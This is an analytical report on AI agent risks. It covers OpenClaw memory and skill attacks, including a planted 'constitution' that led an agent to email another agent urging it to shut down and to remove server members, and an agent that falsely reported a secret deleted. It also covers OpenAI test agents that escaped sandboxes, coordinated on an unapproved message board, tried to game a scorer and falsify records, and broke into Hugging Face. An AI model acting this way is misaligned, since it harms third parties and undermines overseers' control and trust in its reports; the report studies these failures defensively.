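The calculation used earlier for repeated attacks on a mailbox also applies to an agent's own errors. If each step has an independent chance p of a harmful error, the chance of at least one in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, that chance is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. To keep the risk of a 1,000-step run below 1%, p would have to be about 0.001%.

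Real steps are not independent. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy will keep acting on that mistake until something corrects it. If one run in ten has such a misunderstanding, giving each of its steps a 1% chance of harm, and the other nine are safe, the average is still 0.1% per step. But only about 10% of 1,000-step runs would do any harm, compared with 63% if the steps were independent, and each harmful run would do harm about ten times on average. When errors cluster like this, the formula overestimates the share of runs that do harm and underestimates the amount of harm in each one.

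The danger also varies from step to step, since many steps only read something or make a change that is easy to reverse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents and classed 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would contain about eight irreversible actions, and most of the risk of lasting harm would come from them. The figure is rough because Claude did the classifying and Anthropic could see each call only in isolation.

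If a check stops a share c of harmful actions and the user can undo a share r of the rest, the chance of lasting harm per step falls from p to p(1 − c)(1 − r). With p at 0.1%, a check that catches 90% of harmful actions and a backup that repairs 90% of the rest cut the risk over a 1,000-step run from 63% to about 1%.

This assumes the check and the backup work independently of the error, which they may not. An agent with enough access can delete a backup along with the original. Lemkin's backup survived, but it helped only because he ignored what the agent told him about it. In the gym case, r was zero.

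### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published their guidance on adopting agents. It sorts the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its work requires, or when someone steals or imitates its identity.
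- Design and configuration risks come from an insecure set-up, such as a system that checks permissions once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks include shortcuts, misread instructions and deception. The agencies' example is an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from connections between agents, tools and data, through which one failure can spread.
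- Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct which component or decision caused an outcome.

The Replit deletion falls under several of these. The agent could write to live data, the service used one database for two purposes, and the agent acted during a freeze.

To illustrate privilege risks, the agencies imagine an organisation whose agent handles procurement. For convenience, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, which lets the attacker alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Replit's case involved no attacker, but the damage there also depended on access that somebody had granted for convenience.

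The agencies' first remedy is least privilege, and they add that each agent should have its own identity and be unable to extend its own permissions. Replit's separate databases apply least privilege and would have protected Lemkin's data. Least privilege would have done little in the gym case, because Andrew's agent needed no special permission to cancel a stranger's place. The flaw was in the booking system, which only the company running it could fix.

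The agencies also want people to approve high-stakes actions, monitor agents and be able to interrupt them. They ask for actions to be reversible, and for agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. Reversibility works best inside systems the organisation controls. A company can restore its own database from a backup, but it can't recall a payment or a message by rolling back its software.

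Their broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing before automating it. Limiting agents to low-risk tasks is sensible for an organisation that cannot yet monitor them, but it assumes that people can recognise such tasks. Booking a gym class and building a prototype both look low-risk. Lemkin's app became risky when live records went into a database that the agent could alter, so an agent's access seems a better guide to risk than the name of its task.

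The advice would also exclude much of the work for which agents are most valuable, including some in cyber defence. The same Australian agency publishes separate guidance on using AI in that field.

### How closely people supervise agents

Human approval helps only if the people giving it pay attention. The best data on this come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and has an interest in showing that the tool needs fewer interruptions.

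Anthropic's study of autonomy, published in February 2026, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's interpretation is that people stop approving each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. That may be a good way to supervise an agent that is gradually moving towards a bad design, but it is a poor defence against a deletion, which may be over before anyone can react.

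People also supervised agents less on complex tasks. Among agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones.

When Claude Code asks for permission, people grant it 97% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That could be reasonable if nearly all the requests were harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

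Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI model, a classifier, reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it rates as dangerous. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it let through, so having a tired reviewer check the rest would have added little. In the formula above, with p at 0.1%, reviewers who catch 13.6% of harmful actions reduce the risk of a 1,000-step run from 63% to 58%, while a classifier that catches 89% reduces it to about 10%.

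The testers knew they were in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so the experiment may exaggerate how careless people are at work. The classifier may also be less reliable than its score suggests. Anthropic had earlier tried such a classifier on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and it missed 17% of them. The company said auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

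Approving every step also takes time. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Those customers chose auto mode, so they may differ in other ways, and more proposed changes do not always mean better software. But some of these customers' agents work through the night, which they couldn't do if they had to wait for a person at each step.

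People pay more attention when the question is important. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. This favours the agencies' approach of reserving human approval for important decisions. If about eight actions in a thousand are irreversible, a person could review those eight carefully. But they are hard to identify beforehand, since a command to cancel a gym booking can look routine even when the booking belongs to someone else.

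A classifier faces the same difficulty. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. When one user asked an agent to "clean up" a pull request, for example, the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Lemkin's freeze should be easier for a classifier to handle, because he had said outright that nothing was to change. Andrew, by contrast, had only asked whether something was possible. Anthropic instructs its classifier not to treat such a question as consent, and to count anything the agent decides to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

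## Memory and extensions: OpenClaw, 2026

The agents in the gym case and in Summer Yue's inbox both ran on OpenClaw, which people install on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps. Willison (2026) dates its first code to November 2025 and says it has since changed its name several times. OpenClaw keeps a lasting memory and accepts extensions written by strangers. These features make it more useful, but they also let an attack continue after the conversation in which it began.

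### What the agent can reach

A program called the gateway runs on the user's machine and connects a language model of the user's choice to their accounts. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) lists WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, iMessage and Signal among the apps OpenClaw works with. The user messages the agent as they would a colleague, and the agent can run commands, edit files and use the internet. By default, it runs commands on the host machine without asking for approval. OpenClaw's documentation calls this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself".

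That default makes sense if only one person gives the agent orders. The OpenClaw project assumes one trusted operator per gateway and warns that the software does not protect people from one another if they share an agent. It advises people who don't trust each other to use separate gateways and credentials. It also treats anyone who can change the gateway's files as a trusted operator. An outsider who gained operator access could do whatever the agent can do. The project gives users a checklist to complete before they expose a gateway to the internet.

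OpenClaw stores its memory in ordinary text files. Some contain the agent's operating instructions, its personality and a profile of the user, and OpenClaw includes these in the model's context on every turn. Others hold long-term memories and daily logs, which the agent can search. The agent can edit all these files, including its own instructions. It can also act without a message from anyone, because by default the gateway prompts it every 30 minutes to work through a checklist.

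### Skills written by strangers

OpenClaw's extensions, called skills, are packages built around a file of plain-language instructions. Anyone can share a skill on ClawHub, the official marketplace, which had more than 56,000 skills by July 2026. Users can ask the agent to install a skill by name. If the agent is unsure which one they mean, it searches ClawHub and takes the top result, so attackers have good reason to manipulate the rankings.

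Within months, attackers had published malicious skills on ClawHub. Koi Security began auditing it in late January 2026 and on 1 February disclosed a campaign known as ClawHavoc. According to *ASTELD* (2026), Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%. The antivirus company Bitdefender scanned more widely and found over 824 among more than 10,700, or about 8%. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February another security company, Antiy, had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. These counts overlap, so they can't be added. All three companies sell protection against such attacks. The counts also don't show how many people installed the skills or lost anything.

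The campaign required little effort from the attackers. To publish a skill, they needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. They chose names similar to those of popular skills and inflated their own skills' download counts and ratings.

Some of the skills barely used the agent. They displayed a fake error message with instructions to fix it by pasting in a command, which installed software that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. A chatbot that repeated the same instructions could have caused the same harm, because the user ran the command. But *Towards Secure Agent Skills* also describes skills that directed the agent itself to find credentials on the computer and send them out, which requires a system that can read files and transmit data.

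Malware scanners are poorly suited to this second type because they look for malicious code, and a skill can do damage through ordinary sentences. OpenClaw adopted the scanning service VirusTotal after ClawHavoc, which *ASTELD* describes as insufficient for this reason. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites a study by Koc and colleagues that compared three scanners on 67,453 skills submitted to ClawHub. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, over 80% were flagged by only one, and 0.69% were flagged by all three. The scanners must be missing many malicious skills or raising many false alarms, but these figures don't show which. If ClawHub blocked every skill that any scanner flagged, it would stop more attacks but might also remove many legitimate skills.

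Any software that depends on strangers' code carries part of this risk. In early 2026 an attacker stole the publishing credentials for Axios, a widely used software library, and released a malicious version that affected OpenClaw installations. Extensions can also fail without an attacker. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a large, AI-assisted rewrite of OpenClaw that broke many existing skills at once.

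### How stored text changes an attack

An indirect prompt injection usually has to work while the model is reading the attacker's text. If an agent saves that text to memory, it can take effect weeks later, when the original email or web page is no longer in the model's context. The model may then find the text among the owner's real preferences, with no sign that a stranger wrote it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call such memory "silently authoritative", because the system later treats a passing exchange as established knowledge.

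Their paper is a perspective piece without measurements, but *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example from a live OpenClaw agent. The agent, Ash, was one of several that researchers were allowed to try to break. A tester who was not Ash's owner suggested that they write a constitution for their chat server, a set of rules for running it. Ash agreed and saved a link to the document in its memory file. At that point, anyone who checked the memory would have found a link to reasonable-looking rules.

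The constitution was on a website where the tester could edit it. The tester later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. On one of them, Ash had to try to make other agents shut down. When the tester asked Ash what day it was and told it to check the constitution, Ash sent another agent, Flux, a manipulative email meant to make it shut down. The tester also added a list of banned members. When asked to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server, including one of the researchers.

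Ash's memory held only a link to a document and a record that the document contained the rules. The harmful instructions were in the document, so the tester could change what Ash did without touching Ash's files. Ash needed a reminder before it acted, but an agent that had the document on its half-hourly checklist might not.

A chat model that discards its context after each conversation would have been much harder to exploit this way. The tester would have had to present the rules again each time, and the model could only have drafted the email to Flux for somebody else to send. A chatbot with memory could have kept the link but couldn't have removed anyone from the server.

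### When an instruction disappears

An agent's memory can also fail without an attacker. An agent may follow an instruction to confirm before acting until the harness shortens a long history, which engineers call compaction, and drops the instruction. Li and colleagues cite Yue's account as evidence that this has happened in real use, with an agent taking destructive actions after compaction had removed the user's constraints.

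It is hard to say how often compaction drops a rule. The closest measurement that Li and colleagues cite is an experiment by Hadeliya and colleagues, in which models' refusal rates shifted by 30–70% when the context exceeded 100,000 tokens. This suggests that safety behaviour becomes unreliable in long sessions, but the experiment tested long contexts rather than compacted ones.

As a partial remedy, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save anything important to its memory files before compaction. A user can also put a rule in the operating instructions, which the model receives on every turn, instead of only in the chat. But the agent can edit those instructions, so if an attacker gets a false rule into them, the model will receive that on every turn too. A limit outside the agent's control is safer. If Yue's agent had been able to read her email but not delete it, she would have kept her messages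 no matter what the agent forgot.

### Six agents and twenty testers

Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in February 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to test them. Each agent had its own virtual machine, email account, files and command line. The agents talked to people and other agents on Discord, a chat service. Four used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Some researchers made ordinary requests, while others impersonated owners or tried to manipulate the agents.

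The agents often obeyed people who had no authority over them. Ash gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a social security number contained in an email, but disclosed the number and bank details when asked for the full email.

A researcher also changed their Discord name to that of Ash's owner. Ash detected the impersonation in the channel where they had been talking, because the account's ID hadn't changed. But in a new private channel, Ash had no record of that exchange and accepted the impostor as its owner. It then deleted its memory files and gave the impostor administrative access.

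In another case, a researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its whole email set-up with the researcher's approval and reported that the secret was gone. The owner could still see the email in the online mailbox and had to reinstall the email software by hand. A passive model with access to the same mailbox might have leaked its contents, but it could not have reset the account or deleted any files.

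The agents also resisted many attempts to misuse them. Ash rejected more than 14 variants of prompt injection, including encoded commands, instructions inside images and fake administrator tags. It also refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even when the researcher called this a harmless exercise. Jarvis refused to alter stored emails, although it was technically able to.

Ash was also the agent that accepted the constitution. It refused obvious attacks but went along with one that looked like a shared project. It would have scored very well on a safety test made up of obvious injections.

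The study was small and exploratory. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often, and they did not record every failed attempt. They had no comparison group of agents without memory, so the study can't show how much memory contributed. People prompted most of the agents' actions, and the agents seldom planned work for themselves.

The set-up also went against OpenClaw's advice. In a revised version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that OpenClaw's agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not have direct access to them. They also say they gave the agents wider command-line access than the default. The failures are therefore better evidence about agents shared by a group than about an assistant that takes instructions only from its owner.

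The original *Agents of Chaos* paper says that two agents set up to reply to each other's messages kept going for at least nine days, but the paper's website says they stopped after about an hour. The researchers have published their logs and keep a page of proposed corrections, *Suggestions*, so outsiders can check such claims.

### From one agent to another

Ash sent Jarvis the link to the constitution, although nobody had told it to. Jarvis had a different owner, whom the researchers had invented for the test. Shapira and colleagues don't report that Jarvis followed the rules, but the tester now had a way to influence a second agent without contacting it.

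This kind of spread is harder to undo when the agents have different owners. Ash's owner could delete the link from Ash's memory but not from anything Jarvis had saved, and Jarvis's owner might never learn where the document came from. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI owned all the agents.

False claims can spread the same way. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as Ash's owner gave it an invented accusation against a named man and told it to warn everyone. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and worried recipients wrote back within minutes. It also tried to post the claim on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had gained 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks, but its account happened to be suspended.

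Ash had earlier posted on Moltbook about the secret email. An agent from outside the laboratory then put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for stealing a password. A researcher had given Ash the password and asked it to delete the message, so the other agent had misreported a clumsy mistake as theft.

Agents can also share useful information through the same channels. Doug, one of the two agents running on Claude, taught the other, Mira, how to download research papers. Doug also noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to them both, and warned Mira, which had already complied. The two then agreed on a more cautious policy. But agreement between agents is weak evidence that they are right. When a researcher emailed both to say that an impostor had taken over their owner's Discord account, they checked by asking that same account. They correctly concluded that it had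 not been taken over, but an impostor would have given them the same reassurance.

Researchers have tested this area less than others. Baek and colleagues examined 22 red-teaming studies that had released their materials and found that most tested single agents, with less attention to threats that persist over time or involve complex groups of agents.

### Making memory safer

People want memory and skills because an assistant without them is tedious to use. When Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept replying to messages it had already answered. A chat model could have drafted good replies, but the owner would have had to give it each email and keep track of what had been sent.

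The researchers first had the agent devise its own way to track its replies, then told it to answer only unread messages. The second solution is simpler and safer because the mailbox already recorded which messages were unread, so the agent didn't need a separate record that somebody could corrupt.

If an agent needs its own memory, a person can review what it saves. *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), a page on the study's website, counts 707 file edits by three of the agents over 22 days. Only 71 were to long-term memory, about one per agent per day, which is few enough for an owner to read. Such a review would probably have missed the constitution, because the link looked harmless when Ash saved it. If Ash had saved a fixed copy instead of a link, the tester could not have changed it later.

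An owner can also keep strangers' material separate from the agent's instructions. This should help against poisoning, but it can also hide warnings. Ash accepted the impostor in the private channel because its earlier suspicions had not carried over from the other channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the instructions the agent sees in every channel. The agent could then identify its owner in any channel, while a stranger's proposals would stay in the conversation where they began.

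An agent can retain information after deleting it from its memory files. When a researcher complained that Ash had published people's names, Ash removed the names from its memory files and said the record was gone. The names were still in the context of its current session, and another researcher soon showed that Ash's claim was false. A reliable delete function would also have to cover active sessions and logs, and it still couldn't reach copies held by other people's agents.

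In *Remembering More, Risking More*, agents that favoured recent material did better, which gives some experimental support for keeping less. Review and separation are so far supported mostly by argument. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend human review and the option to suspend memory updates when a conversation looks risky, but they did not test either. A useful trial would compare the same agent with reviewed and unreviewed memory, and let attackers who know about the review try to get past it. They could, for example, copy the tester who used a document that became harmful only after Ash had saved the link.

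## Agents that left their task: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test, and they attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on it. Nobody told them to break in, unlike in the OpenClaw study, where it usually took a person to make an agent misbehave.

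The fullest accounts are two reports that came out together on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers events from the spring onwards, including the company's response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It deals mostly with 7 to 13 July and with the reasoning the agents recorded.

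### The test

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a particular security flaw. The agent has to use it to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. To measure a model's full capability, the company runs the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no access to other systems. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but the agents shared one service for installing software packages.

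METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

### Warnings from May onwards

The agents began leaving one another notes two months before the break-in. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a request in the shared package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents came across such notes the next day and added their own, turning the service into a message board that nobody had approved. OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for the service, so they could do this without hacking anything.

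By 26 May, some agents had used information from the board to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed the forbidden internet access.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' traffic brought the service down, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it.

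OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and told the software's maker. It resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders had not yet understood how significant the messages between agents were. The repair closed one route, but the new runs still included impossible tasks and agents trained while the earlier board was in use.

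### The break-in

On 8 July, agents again got past their isolation and reached the internet, and some set up new message boards. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, either by then or over the next few days. About 1,200 of them used the main board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of the agents therefore took no part in the attack, though many may never have come across the board. But METR looked at 533 agents that were already active on the board when the attack took off, and over 90% of them quickly joined in.

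On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of agents left their tasks and joined the attack. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several of the company's server clusters.

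The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They took production credentials, some internal data, and a private file of test material from a user's account, and they downloaded four private code repositories. One agent changed a private repository and proposed the change for Hugging Face's software, but the change never went into use. Along the way, the agents broke into a test system that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base.

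A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

### How OpenAI traced the attack to itself

OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

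ExploitGym was still running on 19 July, when agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and set off an alert. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service during its investigation.

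OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day, blocked the test, and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. Its staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model.

### A cheat that would have worked

The agents had found a way to cheat before they turned to Hugging Face. Within hours of starting the main board, they had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag without breaking into anything. OpenAI's scoring checked only the flag, so METR concludes that the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flags they had.

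They held back because they had read the published ExploitGym paper. From it they inferred that the scorer would also check the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by the wrong route. OpenAI had not built that check into its version of the test. Agents called those that had already seen their flag "poisoned", and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs.

The agents spent the following days trying to get past a check that did not exist. Some tried to replace the target program with an easier one. Others tried to falsify the record of their own actions or tamper with the scoring. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts, because agents hoped to find records there showing how the scorer worked.

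METR had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The main reason was understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more than METR does. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because METR did not check the classifications closely and found the two motives hard to separate.

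The attack did not improve the agents' scores. The newsletter EHO Musings describes the agents as hacking a reward function they had imagined.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* reproduces a list of four patterns that OpenAI blames for the incident. The first is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The others are persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

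OpenAI traces the reward hacking to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it, and received the reward. In another, an agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the interface had no function for this. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time there, and was rewarded too.

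OpenAI found that cheating and this kind of probing became more common as training went on. The company tries to repair faulty tasks, but says it can't catch them all at the scale of its training. Deciding what to punish is also hard, because users often want an agent to find a shortcut.

### Tasks that nobody could solve

Reward hacking explains the cheating, but an agent with a solvable task had much less reason to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one, since (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

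This fits the explanation that task persistence, an agent's tendency to keep trying when a task is blocked or impossible, led agents to the board. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part. The two effects are hard to separate because an agent stops when it solves its task, while one with an impossible task can continue until its budget runs out, which gives it more time to find the board.

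The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into through the intended flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, well above 198. One possible explanation is that models got the flag for some of these by a forbidden route, and OpenAI's scoring counted those answers as correct.

EHO Musings argues that the agents needed a rule that showing a task can't be done within its limits counts as success. This seems sensible, but it would give agents a reason to declare hard tasks impossible. OpenAI could discourage that by including tasks it knows are solvable and penalising agents that give up on them.

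Training agents to give up sooner would make them less useful for ordinary work, since an agent that stopped at the first missing file would be little use overnight. The blogger ndurner points out in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t* that professional users of coding agents rely on the same persistence when they leave an agent to pursue a goal for hours.

Given an impossible task, a model that only answers would have returned a failed solution, or perhaps a false claim of success, and stopped. Hugging Face would have been safe from it, but OpenAI would have learned less. Attackers can run a model as an agent, so a developer has to test it as an agent to find out how dangerous it could be. A person could run a passive model's suggestions and report the results back, but not for tens of thousands of attempts lasting up to several days.

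### Assignments from other agents

OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams through an approved tool. It believes that they generalised from this and that some learned to improvise channels when the tool was missing. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

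The board let agents do things that one agent could not do alone. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scorer behaves. Some agents near the end of their budgets therefore left behind programs that would report to the board once scoring began. Doing this could make those agents fail their own tasks, and only other agents could benefit.

One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number that METR withholds, became a coordinator, though nobody at OpenAI had given it that role. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work from it, directly or through others.

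Agents sometimes abandoned their tasks at the request of others. One still had a very large budget when the board asked it to end its run early as an experiment. In its recorded reasoning, it judged that its prospects were perhaps already near zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." When another agent hesitated to keep a similar promise, a third pressed it to follow through, arguing that the results would help hundreds of others.

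The effect resembles an indirect prompt injection, although no attacker planted the messages. METR says the agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions, and reports one researcher's suggestion that training in teamwork could explain this. Ash had followed the tester's constitution in much the same way, but in this case the messages came from agents that had the same owner, and usually the same model, as the agents reading them.

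Agents could also restrain each other. One agent that had found working email credentials considered writing to a dataset's owner to request access, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped it. The agent that vetoed the idea also played an important part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### What the recorded reasoning shows

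These models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI had kept these records, which are better evidence of motive than the apology Replit's agent wrote afterwards.

Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes an agent that called using a leaked credential "arguably unauthorized" and added, "Could be risky. Yet goal solution."

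METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw and a warning that other approaches would fail. One agent judged the activity on the board to be malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's servers, but kept using the stolen credentials.

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone. Some reasoned that it was not their task, or that they had no way to do it.

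When Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* appeared in July, OpenAI had published nothing that could show whether the model knew it was doing wrong. The transcripts partly answer that question. Many agents could identify the limit and crossed it anyway, so ignorance of the rules can't be the general explanation. The evidence in the Replit case was too thin to show this kind of knowing violation.

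There is much less evidence in the records that the agents were hostile to people or trying to escape. Their stated aims were to pass the test and help the other agents. Several accepted that their runs would end, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation. Agents did falsify parts of about 7% of the transcripts, but they did so in small experiments aimed at the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents tried to deceive people, such as a harmless-sounding label on a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

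A chain of thought can also leave out or misstate what led to an action. These records are more credible than they might be because the agents wrote openly about cheating, apparently without expecting a scorer to read that part. OpenAI also tries not to train on chains of thought, since doing so could give a model reason to disguise its reasoning. Even so, writing "unauthorized" shows that an agent can classify the action, but not that the word means to it what it would mean to a person with a conscience.

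### A security lapse or a failure of alignment

Some critics see the incident mainly as a failure by the people running the test. EHO Musings calls it a clear system failure and lists contributing factors, including impossible goals, powerful tools, very large budgets and shared infrastructure. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* stresses how hard it is to contain powerful systems. ndurner objects to describing the agents as rogue AI.

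The dates support this criticism. OpenAI staff first saw the forbidden internet access more than six weeks before the break-in. On 27 June, they had an accurate account of what the agents were doing and let the run continue. Stopping the tests until somebody understood the message board would probably have prevented the attack, whatever the models were inclined to do. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

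OpenAI also calls the incident a failure of alignment, the effort to get an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were "operating under reduced safeguards" and that their actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The best evidence of misalignment is that cheating, probing and the more serious kind of unauthorised communication all increased during training. A better sandbox would have protected Hugging Face without changing the models' tendencies.

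More than one model showed those tendencies. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on a public model, though with reduced safeguards. Some of the agents that attacked OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July ran on a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI for mentioning this only in passing. OpenAI says the model had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

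Poor security explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face and why nobody stopped them, while misalignment explains why they tried. The distinction matters for agents outside a laboratory because a company can't seal off an agent that needs the company's email and payment system to do its job, so it has to rely more on the agent's own restraint.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot". The incident shows that agents can cause serious harm that nobody ordered, but we can't tell from one case whether there will be another warning before something worse.

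### Would the usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI says that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the behaviour. It ran three kinds of check after the incident:

- Its filters for dangerous cyber work would have flagged the models' high-risk ExploitGym output as unsafe.
- In a new test, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the harness and standing instructions used in its products.
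- Its auto-review system, which resembles Claude Code's auto mode, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

METR thought the filters would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, but assessing this was outside its remit. OpenAI describes the second and third results as preliminary, and it was testing for a failure it already knew about.

A hundredfold reduction would be a large improvement, but it would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers if it applied directly to their number. This is only a rough estimate, since a smaller group would have had less help from the board. One agent found the credentials that the others used, and another was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, so even a few capable agents could still do harm.

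The claim is also more reassuring for OpenAI's customers than for other companies on the internet. OpenAI removes these safeguards to measure what a model can do, so during those tests other companies depend on the sandbox to protect them.

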